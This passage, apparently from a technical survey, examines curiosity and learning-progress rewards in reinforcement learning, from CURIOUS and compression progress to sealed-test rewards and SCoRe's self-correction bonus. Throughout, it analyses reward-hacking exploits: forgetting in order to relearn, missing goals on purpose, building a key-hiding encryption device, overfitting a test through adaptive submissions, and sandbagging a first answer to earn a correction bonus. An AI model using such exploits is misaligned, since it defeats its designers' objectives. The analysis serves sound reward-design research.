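4. It spends a fixed share ε of its practice on tasks drawn at random and divides the rest in proportion to absolute learning progress.
5. It uses the same proportions when it trains on stored experience, so a task that is changing quickly gets more of the training as well as more of the attempts.

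Suppose the success rate rises by 0.3 on pushing, falls by 0.1 on picking and placing, and stays level on the other two tasks, and that the random share ε is 0.2. Pushing then gets 65% of the practice, picking and placing 25%, and the other two 5% each. The random share lets the robot detect when a task that was too hard becomes learnable, or when its success rate on a mastered task starts to fall.

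Colas and colleagues tested how well a robot avoids distraction when it chooses tasks by learning progress. They added up to seven impossible tasks, in which the robot had to push cubes that moved randomly out of its reach. With seven of these tasks, a robot that chooses at random spends about 64% of its practice on them. The advantage of choosing by progress grew with the number of impossible tasks.

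In one run, the robot mastered picking and placing, but its success rate dropped at around episode 80,000 because the network was training mostly on other things. The drop raised the measured absolute progress, so the algorithm assigned more practice to that task, and the skill recovered. Since the researchers couldn't trigger such forgetting at will, they simulated a broken sensor instead. The robot first learned four tasks, including pushing the second cube. After 237,500 episodes, they shifted the perceived position of that cube for the rest of the run, and average success fell by about a quarter. Robots that chose tasks by absolute progress took 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of their earlier performance, while robots that chose at random took 78,000. The difference was highly significant over ten trials.

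The comparison is with random choice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of counting declines. A version that counted only gains might also have beaten random choice, though probably with a slower start.

### Counting decline as well as gain

A task chooser that clipped negative progress to zero would give a skill no priority while it was slipping, which is when practice would help most. It would return to the skill only after random practice had produced some improvement. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) explain in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* that absolute progress counts declines because a recent decline is evidence that renewed training may be useful. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) also describes choosing the tasks with the largest improvements or deteriorations. It suggests, as future work, measuring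 progress after the agent has had a chance to adapt to the task. A skill that comes back after a few attempts would then presumably not count as lost.

Using the absolute value of progress brings back a little of the noisy TV problem. If a task succeeds half the time by pure luck, its gains and losses cancel on average, but their absolute values do not. With windows of 100 results, such a task shows about 0.056 of absolute progress indefinitely, while a task that always fails shows none. A robot would therefore keep practising the random task longer than the impossible one. Longer windows reduce the effect but delay the response to real change, and Colas and colleagues concede that their moving averages already respond slowly.

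Absolute progress is useful for guiding practice, but it would be a worse reward to maximise than clipped progress. Suppose an agent lets its success rate fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and then raises it back to 0.8. Without discounting, signed progress adds up to 0, clipped progress to 0.6, and absolute progress to 1.2, because absolute progress rewards forgetting as much as learning. Whether any part of the system would exploit this depends on which part receives the reward and what that part can do.

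### What a task chooser could gain

A task chooser can do little damage because it can't make the robot drop a cube or miss a target. It can only neglect a skill until training on other tasks erodes it. The chooser in *CURIOUS* has no incentive to do this, because it applies a fixed formula to past results and doesn't plan to raise its own future totals. The neural network that moves the arm receives a separate reward, 0 when the goal is met and −1 when it isn't, so it isn't rewarded for progress itself.

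Wasteful cycles could still arise without any incentive to create them. Practice on one skill might erode another, so the chooser would switch to the second, and the first would then erode. Measured progress would stay high while the average level of skill stayed the same.

Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a chooser that is instead trained to look ahead, picking goals to maximise the sum of its future rewards for competence progress. Their formula gives a negative reward when competence falls, so the rewards from successive attempts at a goal add up to the first distance from the goal minus the last. The chooser therefore gains nothing by neglecting a skill in order to relearn it. But the formula counts a loss only when the agent tries the goal again, so a skill that decays and is never retried does not reduce the chooser's total reward.

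Pappalardo and colleagues avoid this gap by counting every task at every step, including those the agent didn't practise. Their objective is the weighted average of performance on all tasks at the end of training. Since the starting performance is fixed, maximising this average is the same as maximising the weighted sum of all the signed changes during training. If an hour of practice raises one skill by 10 points and lowers an equally important one by 15, the hour counts as −5. An algorithm that measures only the practised task would record +10 and schedule another hour.

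One paper shows that always practising the task with the largest expected gain is the best policy if all tasks matter equally, practice on one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how fast the agent learns later. In a shared neural network, practice on one task usually does affect the others. The paper's method therefore uses a language model, before training starts, to estimate how far progress on each task would help with each of the others. To choose a task, the method multiplies each task's recent progress by the sum of that task's own importance and its estimated benefits to other tasks. For tasks where the agent has never succeeded, past progress gives no guidance, so the language model also judges which of them are within reach.

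Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 plain-text goals in the game Craftax. The method helped most when the aim was a single difficult goal, and it made substantial progress on some goals where choosing by progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could use skills it had already learned. However, the language model estimates only helpful effects, so the method does not lower a task's priority when the task erodes other skills.

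Curricula for training language models can use current skill, a simpler measure than learning progress. *BOTS* (2025) selects training tasks by estimating the probability that the model will answer each one correctly. A progress-based curriculum would track how these estimates change.

### Policies that could forget and relearn

A policy rewarded for progress has more ways to affect its reward than a task chooser, because it decides what the learner experiences. Hou, An and Du (2025) train such a policy in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates the error the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is the log of that estimate minus the log of the actual error, so it is negative when predictions get worse.

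The reward resists noise well. In a simulated maze with 2,176 positions, agents visited 1,434 of them on average when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the view whenever they stood idle. Both were the best results among the methods compared, although another method came first without noise. In a driving problem without noise, the agents covered 76.5% of the possible situations, and four of the six rival methods covered more. With noise, the agents' coverage fell to 67.0%, while each rival lost between a third and nearly nine tenths of its coverage. The best rival reached 61.0%, and the difference is within the spread of results over five runs.

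An agent rewarded for learning progress can earn more by forgetting, depending on how progress is measured. Suppose practice in one room lowers a world model's error there from 0.5 to 0.3, and long training in other rooms then pushes it back up to 0.5. If progress is the difference in error just before and just after each update on the current situation, as in Schmidhuber's remedy, the reward is signed but misses this increase, because it happened while the agent was training on other rooms. When the agent comes back, it can earn another 0.2 for relearning the same thing. If progress is instead the change in error within a region since the last visits, which is also signed, the agent loses 0.2 on its return before earning 0.2 for relearning, so it gains nothing from having forgotten.

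If the world model were a lookup table, the two would agree, since each entry changes only when the agent visits that situation. Schmidhuber allowed for lookup tables but used neural networks in the experiment. It is less clear whether the two agree in Hou and colleagues' method. Their second network learns from a limited queue of recent errors, so its estimate for a room the agent left long ago is a guess. They also retrain the world model on stored experience, which should slow forgetting. They prove that, under their assumptions about noise and learning, the reward is at least proportional to the information gained from new data, but the proof doesn't cover what the world model forgets about other situations.

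An agent rewarded for competence progress can earn reward without forgetting anything, by missing a goal on purpose and then reaching it. A signed reward penalizes the miss, except on the first attempt, when there is no earlier result to compare it with, so the agent can set a low baseline without penalty by doing poorly on that attempt. *CURIOUS* avoids this too, because its policy is rewarded for reaching goals, not for progress.

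None of these experiments shows an agent forgetting deliberately. The lapse that Colas and colleagues observed was an accident of training, and the researchers caused the sensor failure themselves. Hou and colleagues measured coverage and game scores, which wouldn't distinguish a policy that learns new things from one that also relearns old ones. The case for deliberate forgetting therefore rests on how the reward is calculated. To test it, researchers would need a world model small enough to forget quickly and a policy that looks far enough ahead to connect neglecting something now with being rewarded for relearning it later.

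### Taking the bonus back

When a curiosity bonus is meant only to help an agent find the real reward, designers can convert it into potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving the bonus as usual until the last step of an episode, then subtracting the total, scaled up to offset discounting. With γ = 0.9, an agent that earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode loses about 2.35 on the third. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the deduction are each worth 1.9, so they cancel. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same requires that no bonus depend on the agent's later actions.

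The deduction comes late on purpose, because an agent that learned early that the bonus adds nothing in the long run would stop exploring. But the deduction also penalises whatever the agent does at the end of an episode, which is often the most useful part of an exploration task. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final deduction is zero on average.

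One test was a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned a bonus for visiting positions, which shrank with each return. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest bonuses tested. (The discount factor also differed, at 0.99 and 0.995.)

| Reward | Small bonus: training steps needed | Small bonus: final episode length | Large bonus: training steps needed | Large bonus: final episode length |
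|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted and normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Converted only | 2.29 million | 37.1 | did not learn | 634.7 |
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not learn | 634.8 |

Converting the bonus slowed learning slightly when the bonus was small enough to do little harm. When the bonus was large, the agent with the ordinary, unconverted version learned much more slowly and took longer routes, presumably because it kept making visits to collect the bonus. In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. An agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus, which rewarded errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, never reached the goal. With the normalised conversion, the agent did as well as one without a bonus. On a much longer cliff, no agent learned a reliable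 route in the time allowed.

Later work widens the method. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that a more general family of corrections includes every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this family still applies only to tasks that end. It also notes that a successor method, introduced in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), corrects the bonus during training instead of restricting its form.

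Forbes and colleagues did not test a bonus for learning progress, but one that depends only on past and present experience would meet their condition for conversion. If an agent forgot and relearned, the converted bonus would then deduct whatever it earned within the episode. During training, the agent may still pursue the bonus for a long time before it learns about the deduction. Like all potential-based shaping, the converted bonus also can't make learning itself the goal.

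## Progress measured on data the agent chooses

Schmidhuber later extended learning progress to everything an agent has observed. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for shorter programs that reproduce it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved, which is called *compression progress*. For example, Newton's law of gravity lets a physicist record thousands of falling apples in far fewer bits, because most of each fall follows from the law. Schmidhuber argues that the same drive explains science, art, music and jokes.

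Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to store a history h. If the agent has compressor pₜ at time t and the history has since grown to hₜ₊₁, the reward for finding a new compressor is

C(pₜ, hₜ₊₁) − C(pₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁).

Both compressors work on the same data, so the agent earns no reward for switching to something easier to compress. It also earns none for watching noise, or for staying in a dark room once it has noticed that the room stays dark. Forgetting an old room while studying a new one lowers the reward, because the old room is still in the history. A before-and-after comparison on the current situation alone would not penalize this forgetting. However, each evaluation has to cover the whole history, which Schmidhuber admits may take many time steps.

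### Why signed rewards need not cancel

Schmidhuber's reward is a signed difference, but the yardstick grows. Write Lₜ for the compressed length of the history at time t, and aₜ₊₁ for the arrival cost of new data, the extra bits that the old compressor needs to store it. The reward is then Lₜ + aₜ₊₁ − Lₜ₊₁. Starting from an empty history, the rewards up to time T add up to

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) − L_T.

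When the rewards are added up, the intermediate compressed lengths cancel, but the bits added by new data remain in the total. A million bits that look random make the stored history a million bits longer without reducing the agent's reward. If the agent later finds a way to compress them, it earns reward for the full reduction in length.

The designer could also subtract the length that each new observation adds to the compressed history. The total reward would then be −L_T, and the agent would do best by sitting in the dark, where its history compresses to almost nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to look at new things only if the reward leaves out this added length.

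An agent can still earn at most about one bit of reward per bit observed, because a sensible compressor can always store new data uncompressed and so never needs more bits to encode it on arrival than it received. To get close to that rate, the agent needs data that looks random when it arrives but later proves compressible to almost nothing.

### A device that hides a key

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, agreed that science compresses observations, but said an agent could make far more compression progress by building something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. He recounts the exchange in *AI Alignment*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

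Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts a million ones with it, and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the agent can't tell this stream from a million coin flips and has to store all of it. Once the device displays the key, the agent can replace the stream with a note that it consists of a million ones encrypted with that key. The table shows two rounds. It leaves out the decryption program, which takes a few thousand bits, because the agent stores it only once.

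| Event | Bits needed by the old compressor | Bits needed by the new compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stream arrives | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| First key arrives | 1,000,256 | 256 | 1,000,000 |
| Second stream arrives | 1,000,256 | 1,000,256 | 0 |
| Second key arrives | 1,000,512 | 512 | 1,000,000 |

After a hundred rounds, the agent has earned 100 million bits of reward, within 0.03% of the ceiling. Its compressed history is 25,600 bits long and consists entirely of old keys, which are useless for predicting the next stream. Each encrypted stream is a manufactured setback. Subtracting losses in full from the reward doesn't prevent this, because the compressor never gets worse at anything. The device must pick the keys itself, since an agent that knew the key could compress the stream from the first bit.

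The result also depends on what counts as the compressor. In Schmidhuber's simplest version, the compressor is a program that prints the history, and it is measured by its own length. Such a program must contain each stream in full until the key arrives, so the agent is rewarded every round. A designer could instead use a general method that tries every new string as a key to older data. Once the agent had this method, a new key would shrink the history without changing the compressor, so the agent would get no reward after the first round unless the device used a new cipher each time.

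Yudkowsky's account includes no reply from Schmidhuber. The 2008 paper predicts that an agent will lose interest in data that has resisted compression and seems likely to keep resisting it. That doesn't cover the device, because in the agent's experience every stream eventually becomes compressible. The paper also assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future, but an agent that can build the device can make this assumption false.

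### Looks's two caveats

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar example by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The agent stores the sequence, looks up the seed, and recodes the sequence as the seed plus the generator. It can make the resulting compression progress as large as it likes by using a longer seed and sequence, although most people would find this very dull.

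Looks shows that the problem disappears if running time doesn't matter and the agent can find any program, however slow. A short program could then try every possible seed until one reproduced the start of the sequence, then print the rest. The agent would already have a short description of the sequence, so learning the seed would not shorten it.

Learning the seed gains little if the measure gives even a small weight to running time. Schmidhuber suggests adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. For a sequence of 2ⁿ bits generated from an n-bit seed, Looks finds that learning the seed then gains at most about log n bits. For the million-bit stream above, the search would measure roughly 520 bits (256 for the start of the stream and 264 for the running time) and the key roughly 276, so learning the key would gain about 250 bits instead of a million.

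But no real agent can try 2²⁵⁶ keys. As Looks notes, Schmidhuber meant compression progress for agents with limited computing power, and such agents can't find the short description without help. Looks therefore proposes *weighted compression progress*, which gives no weight to pseudorandom sequences and positive weight to data such as books and human faces. The reward then depends on the designer's list of what matters, and the proposal doesn't settle what weight an encrypted photograph of a face should get.

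The second caveat is that people and many animals don't discount by a constant factor γ. They behave more as if a reward r that comes after t units of time were worth r/(1 + t). Suppose a person can choose between a reward of 10 in ten days and 15 in twelve days. By this formula the rewards are now worth 0.91 and 1.15, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On the tenth day they are worth 10 and 5, so the person takes the smaller one. An agent with γ = 0.9 per day prefers the larger reward throughout.

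Someone who discounts like this can't follow the sequence of discoveries with the greatest total progress, because they keep choosing easy patterns close at hand. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer paintings and music that reveal their patterns gradually. This weakens compression progress as a theory of human taste, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine would build the device.

### Predicting which data will yield progress

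Looks thanks Schmidhuber for helpful discussion but reports no answer. Schmidhuber returned to the subject in a 2026 position paper, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026). They point out that an agent has to choose what to study before it can know how much compression progress the effort will bring. Their conference slides for the paper, *Position*, therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress "under further engagement".

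Herrmann and Schmidhuber add a new object to the agent's compressed experience and study how the shortest program that produces both shrinks as its allowed running time increases. The length falls in sudden drops, which represent discoveries. They prove that, under each of two broad assumptions about what data the world contains, the chance of another drop roughly halves with each extra bit of program complexity the agent has explored since the last one. After ten bits without a drop, the chance is about one in a thousand. The size and number of earlier drops hardly affect this chance. Under a third assumption, which makes slow programs very unlikely, the expected further progress is close to zero from the start.

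The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, one of which had about 2.3 billion such programs. As in the theory, recent progress predicted further progress.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber don't discuss devices that hide a key, and their rule of thumb would favour one. Other things being equal, they recommend the object that has yielded progress most recently, which an encrypting device does repeatedly. They suggest that agents could also learn what to expect from different kinds of data, such as noise or mathematical proofs. An agent that learned about the device would correctly predict another million bits of progress. Better forecasts can't solve the problem, because the progress is real by the measure that the agent is trying to maximise. They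 also want learning systems to generate their own data and tasks without human filtering, which would put an agent in a good position to build such a device.

### Scoring progress on a sealed test

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) let the agent train on any data it chooses, but base its reward only on test questions from a fixed source that it can't select, alter or inspect. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it.

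Let E(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on these questions. The loss on one question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This is also the length of the code needed to store that answer, so a falling loss is still compression progress. The reward at each step is E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ), so a rise in E gives a negative reward of the same size. Since E is the same function at every step, the rewards telescope to E(θ₀) − E(θ_T), the true improvement from start to finish. The encrypting device brings no reward unless its streams happen to be on the test.

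Noise on the test can produce reward only briefly. Suppose some questions ask about tosses of a fair coin, and the model initially gives heads a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is about 1.74 bits per toss. No model can get below 1 bit, so the model's total reward from the coin is at most about 0.74 bits per toss.

This argument uses the average over all possible questions, whereas a real test has some finite number n. A model can do better on those n questions than it would on others, by luck or by memorising them. Mittal and Gupta define Δₙ as the largest gap between the loss on the test and the true loss, over every model that the agent could reach. They prove that

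total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δₙ.

The intermediate scores cancel, so only errors in the first and last scores affect the total. The test may understate the first model's performance by up to Δₙ and overstate the last model's by up to Δₙ. These limits don't depend on the number of steps, so a longer run doesn't let the agent cheat more. Mittal and Gupta checked this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

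Everything then depends on Δₙ being small. If the agent can reach only N models, fixed before anyone draws the test questions, and the loss lies between 0 and R, a standard result is that with probability at least 1 − δ

Δₙ ≤ R·√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

Mittal and Gupta treat any probability below 1% as 1%, which caps the loss at R = 4.6. With a thousand models, 512 questions and δ = 0.05, Δₙ is at most 0.47, so the false reward is at most 0.94. Using four times as many questions would halve that bound. Using a million models instead of a thousand would raise Δₙ only to 0.60. A large neural network, however, can take so many forms that some memorise the whole test. Δₙ can then be nearly as large as R, and the theorem, though still true, guarantees almost nothing.

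### Testing the conditions

Mittal and Gupta's experiments used computer-generated puzzles in which a model had to transform a coloured grid according to a hidden rule. Of 32 families of puzzles, 24 were learnable and 8 were pure noise. A program decided which family the model would practise next, and the experimenters varied only the reward that guided the program. They repeated most experiments with 20 random seeds.

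Rewarding progress on the sealed test gave the model an accuracy of 0.387 on the parts of the grid that mattered, close to the 0.391 reached by a program told in advance which families were noise. Choosing at random gave 0.376, and rewarding prediction errors gave 0.338. The program rewarded for prediction errors spent half its practice on noise, compared with 25% for random choice and 21.9% for the program rewarded for test progress. The sealed test therefore guided practice well, but its advantage over random choice was small. Another curiosity reward led to even less practice on noise, 17.9%, but still produced a less accurate model.

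The results are clearer where the experimenters broke a condition of the theorem on purpose.

| Broken condition | Apparent progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| The reward counts gains and ignores losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| The reward uses the model's own training data | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The model trains on the 24 test questions themselves | 2.39 | −1.50 |

In the first experiment, the model moved back and forth between better and worse states and finished slightly worse than it began.

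The second experiment is the closest to Schmidhuber's reward because it uses the agent's own stream of data as the test. Apparent progress was about 40 times true progress. Mittal and Gupta varied how strongly the stream was biased. The overstatement was just as large at the lowest setting as at the middle one, so biased selection can't be the main cause. At the strongest setting, true progress was slightly negative. The overstatement more likely arose because the model was scored on each batch of data around the time it trained on it, and its later forgetting went unrecorded. Under Schmidhuber's rule that old data stays in the history, that forgetting would lower the reward. The factor of 40 therefore doesn't apply to compression progress as he defined it.

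In the third experiment, the model memorised the test, and its performance on fresh questions got worse.

An agent can also overfit a test that it never sees. Mittal and Gupta let an attacker submit models to a test of 200 questions and showed it only each model's score. After 8,000 submissions, apparent progress exceeded progress on fresh questions by 3.24, about twice the allowance of 2Δₙ = 1.64, and the attack succeeded with all 20 seeds. The theorem still holds, because the formula above gives that allowance for 8,000 models fixed in advance. The attacker chose each model based on earlier scores, so it could have reached far more than 8,000 models, and the true Δₙ was larger than the formula's value.

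The attack succeeded with all 20 seeds when the test had up to 800 questions and with none when it had 3,200 or more. With only 200 questions, scoring each submission on a fresh random subset cut the excess to 1.37, just within the allowance. Rounding the scores or releasing only one score cut it to zero, as did the Ladder, which normally releases a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

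These defences make the scores less useful as rewards. A single score can't guide training along the way, and rounding hides small steps. The Ladder doesn't report declines, so an agent rewarded for changes in its scores would be rewarded only for beating its previous best, and would have no reason to keep what it had gained. The theorem requires a penalty for every loss, but the Ladder works partly by withholding information about losses. Mittal and Gupta's experiment measured how far the attacker could cheat, but not how well an honest agent would learn from the protected scores.

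Mittal and Gupta made a model more or less confident on every answer, which changed its loss but none of the answers themselves. An agent rewarded for lowering its loss can therefore earn some reward by stating its confidence more accurately, even if it solves no more puzzles. Its predictions do improve, but perhaps not in the way the designer wanted.

### What a sealed test leaves out

A test fixed in advance can't reward a discovery that nobody foresaw. Suppose a designer in 1600 had fixed a test on falling stones and the positions of the planets. An agent that built a telescope and found the moons of Jupiter would have received no reward for it, and would have lost reward if the time spent on lenses had made it worse at predicting stones. Schmidhuber's reward would have counted the discovery, because the moons would have entered the agent's history. It rewards the agent for anything it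 learns to compress, including data streams that exist only to be compressed.

The reward on a sealed test also runs out. The total reward can't exceed the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, so an agent that has mastered the test has no further reason to explore. This is harmless for a training course but defeats the purpose of a system meant to keep making discoveries.

A designer could keep the old questions and add new ones from time to time. If the score is the total loss over all questions so far and adding a question carries no penalty, the rewards sum, as Schmidhuber's do, to the questions' losses on arrival minus the final total loss. The danger comes from the agent's influence over which questions enter the test, not from the test's growth. If the agent's own finds can become questions, it can fill the test with encrypted streams. Having people choose the questions independently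 prevents this, though the agent could still gain by staying ignorant of a subject until the questions about it arrived.

Mittal and Gupta prove that an agent can't earn large amounts of reward without doing better on the test. They don't claim to show that the test covers everything a user cares about, or that an agent that does better on it is safe.

### Rewarding the loss of uncertainty

*Information gain* measures how much the agent's beliefs about the world improve, rather than how much better it compresses its history. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information as possible. The agent starts with hypotheses about how its environment works and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every observation.

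*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the information gain of an observation as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before it minus their entropy afterwards. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for hypotheses with probabilities wᵢ it equals −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ. An agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses has an entropy of 10 bits and gains one bit each time it rules out half of those that remain. The gains add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy, and entropy is never negative, so this agent can't gain more than 10 bits in total over its lifetime.

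A common variant measures how far each observation moves the agent's beliefs, in either direction. With two hypotheses, a shift from 50% to 90% in favour of one counts as 0.53 bits, and a shift back to 50% counts as another 0.74. The total is 1.27 bits, more than the 1 bit of initial uncertainty, even though the agent's beliefs end where they began. But the agent can't plan to gain reward this way. According to its own beliefs, the evidence is as likely to confirm a hypothesis as that hypothesis's probability implies, so the agent can't expect to be misled and then corrected. The expected total is the same for both measures and can't exceed the initial entropy.

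Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent worked only in worlds without randomness. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he says it might stare at a detuned television forever. A 2013 successor doesn't count noise as information, because static is equally likely under every hypothesis that predicts static. Orseau and colleagues also prove that this agent avoids traps it could not escape and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

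The encrypting device would offer this agent very little. The agent is idealized and has unlimited computing power, so it could work out the key from the first few hundred bits of the stream. It would gain at most the 256 bits of the key, and the later announcement would add nothing. Once it was confident that the device draws its keys at random, it would treat a new key as noise that carries no information about how the world works. The agent also never forgets, so it can't earn reward by relearning.

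Real agents lose much of this protection because they have to approximate the updates, often with neural networks that do forget. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also note that the computation needed to find the best policy for information gain grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Information gain may be more useful as a guide to exploration than as a goal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a reward-seeking agent that explores more when there is more to learn. The paper proves that, with a bounded planning horizon, the agent's performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment.

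Even for the ideal agent, the limit on total reward holds only if the initial entropy is finite. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", meaning after someone has chosen the list of hypotheses and their starting probabilities. A finite list gives a finite limit, but the agent can't learn anything that the list leaves out. Orseau and colleagues focus on a list that contains every computable environment, so it leaves out no computable discovery. The standard starting probabilities for that list have infinite entropy, so the limit no longer applies.

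## Language models rewarded for correcting their own answers

A language model rewarded for improving on its first answer can increase its reward by giving a bad first answer, because it writes both the baseline and the revision. A tutor paid for pupils' gains would need the pupils to do badly beforehand.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this set-up at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model first attempts a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems. It is then told that there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution, in the same words whether its answer was right or wrong. During training, a program compares each answer with the known one and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In ordinary use nothing checks the answer, so the model has to work out for itself whether it made a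 mistake.

Language models were bad at correcting their own answers in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 test problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

### Why rewarding correctness did not teach revision

Kumar and colleagues first had the model imitate corrections built from its own earlier answers. The best version gained only 1.8 points between attempts. Most of the trained models changed their first answers little, and often not at all. A model could also learn to correct a fixed set of old mistakes while getting worse at correcting the new ones it now made.

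They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a correct second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model can earn this reward by learning to correct mistakes, or by giving its best answer at once and repeating it. Both strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems, and repeating is easier to learn. Only learning to correct mistakes helps with new problems that the model gets wrong at first.

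Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Since the model can't improve its first answers much, it has to learn to improve on them in its second answers.

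In the second stage, both answers earn reward, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the points for the two answers. The total is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

When α is above 1, a correct first answer lowers the total reward. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, and their appendix lists α = 10 for both mathematics and code.

| First answer, second answer | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 10 | First attempt's share, α = 10 | Second attempt's share, α = 10 |
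|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 10, a model would earn a total of 11 points for correcting a wrong first answer and 2 for being right both times. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong would earn more on average even if the correction succeeded only one time in five, since 11/5 is more than 2. The bonus is a signed difference, so changing a right answer to a wrong one incurs an equally large penalty. This doesn't remove the incentive to start with a wrong answer, because the penalty applies only when the first answer is right.

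### Which attempt earns the bonus

In all their main experiments with SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own immediate reward (last two columns), not with this total. A wrong first answer therefore gets 0 and a right one gets 1, whatever happens next, so a good correction never causes the update to make the wrong answer before it more probable.

This choice also means that, on average, the bonus only increases the weight on the second answer's reward. The first answer's reward, r₁, is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, so it averages out of the update, like the baseline in GRPO, and leaves (1 + α)r₂. With α = 10, the second answer's reward counts eleven times as much as it would without the bonus.

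The KL penalty would be a weak safeguard by itself. The strong version, with a weight of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, keeps the first answers close to the original model's during the first stage. The second stage, where the bonus applies, has only a general penalty with a weight of 0.01. If the original model gets a question right 99% of the time, making it always answer wrongly requires a KL divergence of at least ln 100, about 4.6, which incurs a penalty of about 0.05 points. If the bonus also counted toward the first attempt's reward, getting that attempt wrong on purpose could gain 9 points.

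Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with later rewards, using a discount factor γ of 0.8 and α = 1. The first attempt's credit is then r₁ + 0.8(2r₂ − r₁), or 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂, so a right first answer still increases it. The model again failed to revise its answers. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong would increase this credit only if α exceeded 1/γ, here 1.25, so this experiment doesn't test that exploit. They report no run that credits the first attempt this way with α = 10.

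### What the SCoRe results show

On MATH, the bonus did not lower first-attempt accuracy, which was 60.0% with and without it. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without, so the bonus raised the gain between attempts from 2.6 points to 4.4. That increase amounts to only nine problems out of 500. The result fits the way SCoRe assigns credit, but it provides little evidence of what a model would do if its first attempt earned part of the bonus.

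The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts, whereas with SCoRe it rose by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so the model had mostly learned to leave right answers alone.

Corrections contributed more on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected 15.2% of the problems, up from 7.9%, and solved 64.6% on its second attempt. Its first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems. Without a HumanEval run that leaves out the bonus, there is no reason to attribute the drop to the bonus.

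Users who read only the first answer may get slightly less accurate answers from a model trained for two attempts. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained for a single attempt scored 61.8% on MATH, 1.8 points higher than SCoRe's first attempt. But its score fell to 59.4% when it was asked to correct itself.

### Small models

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried SCoRe on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training collapsed in the first stage, when the KL divergence of the first answers exploded and the reward fell to zero.

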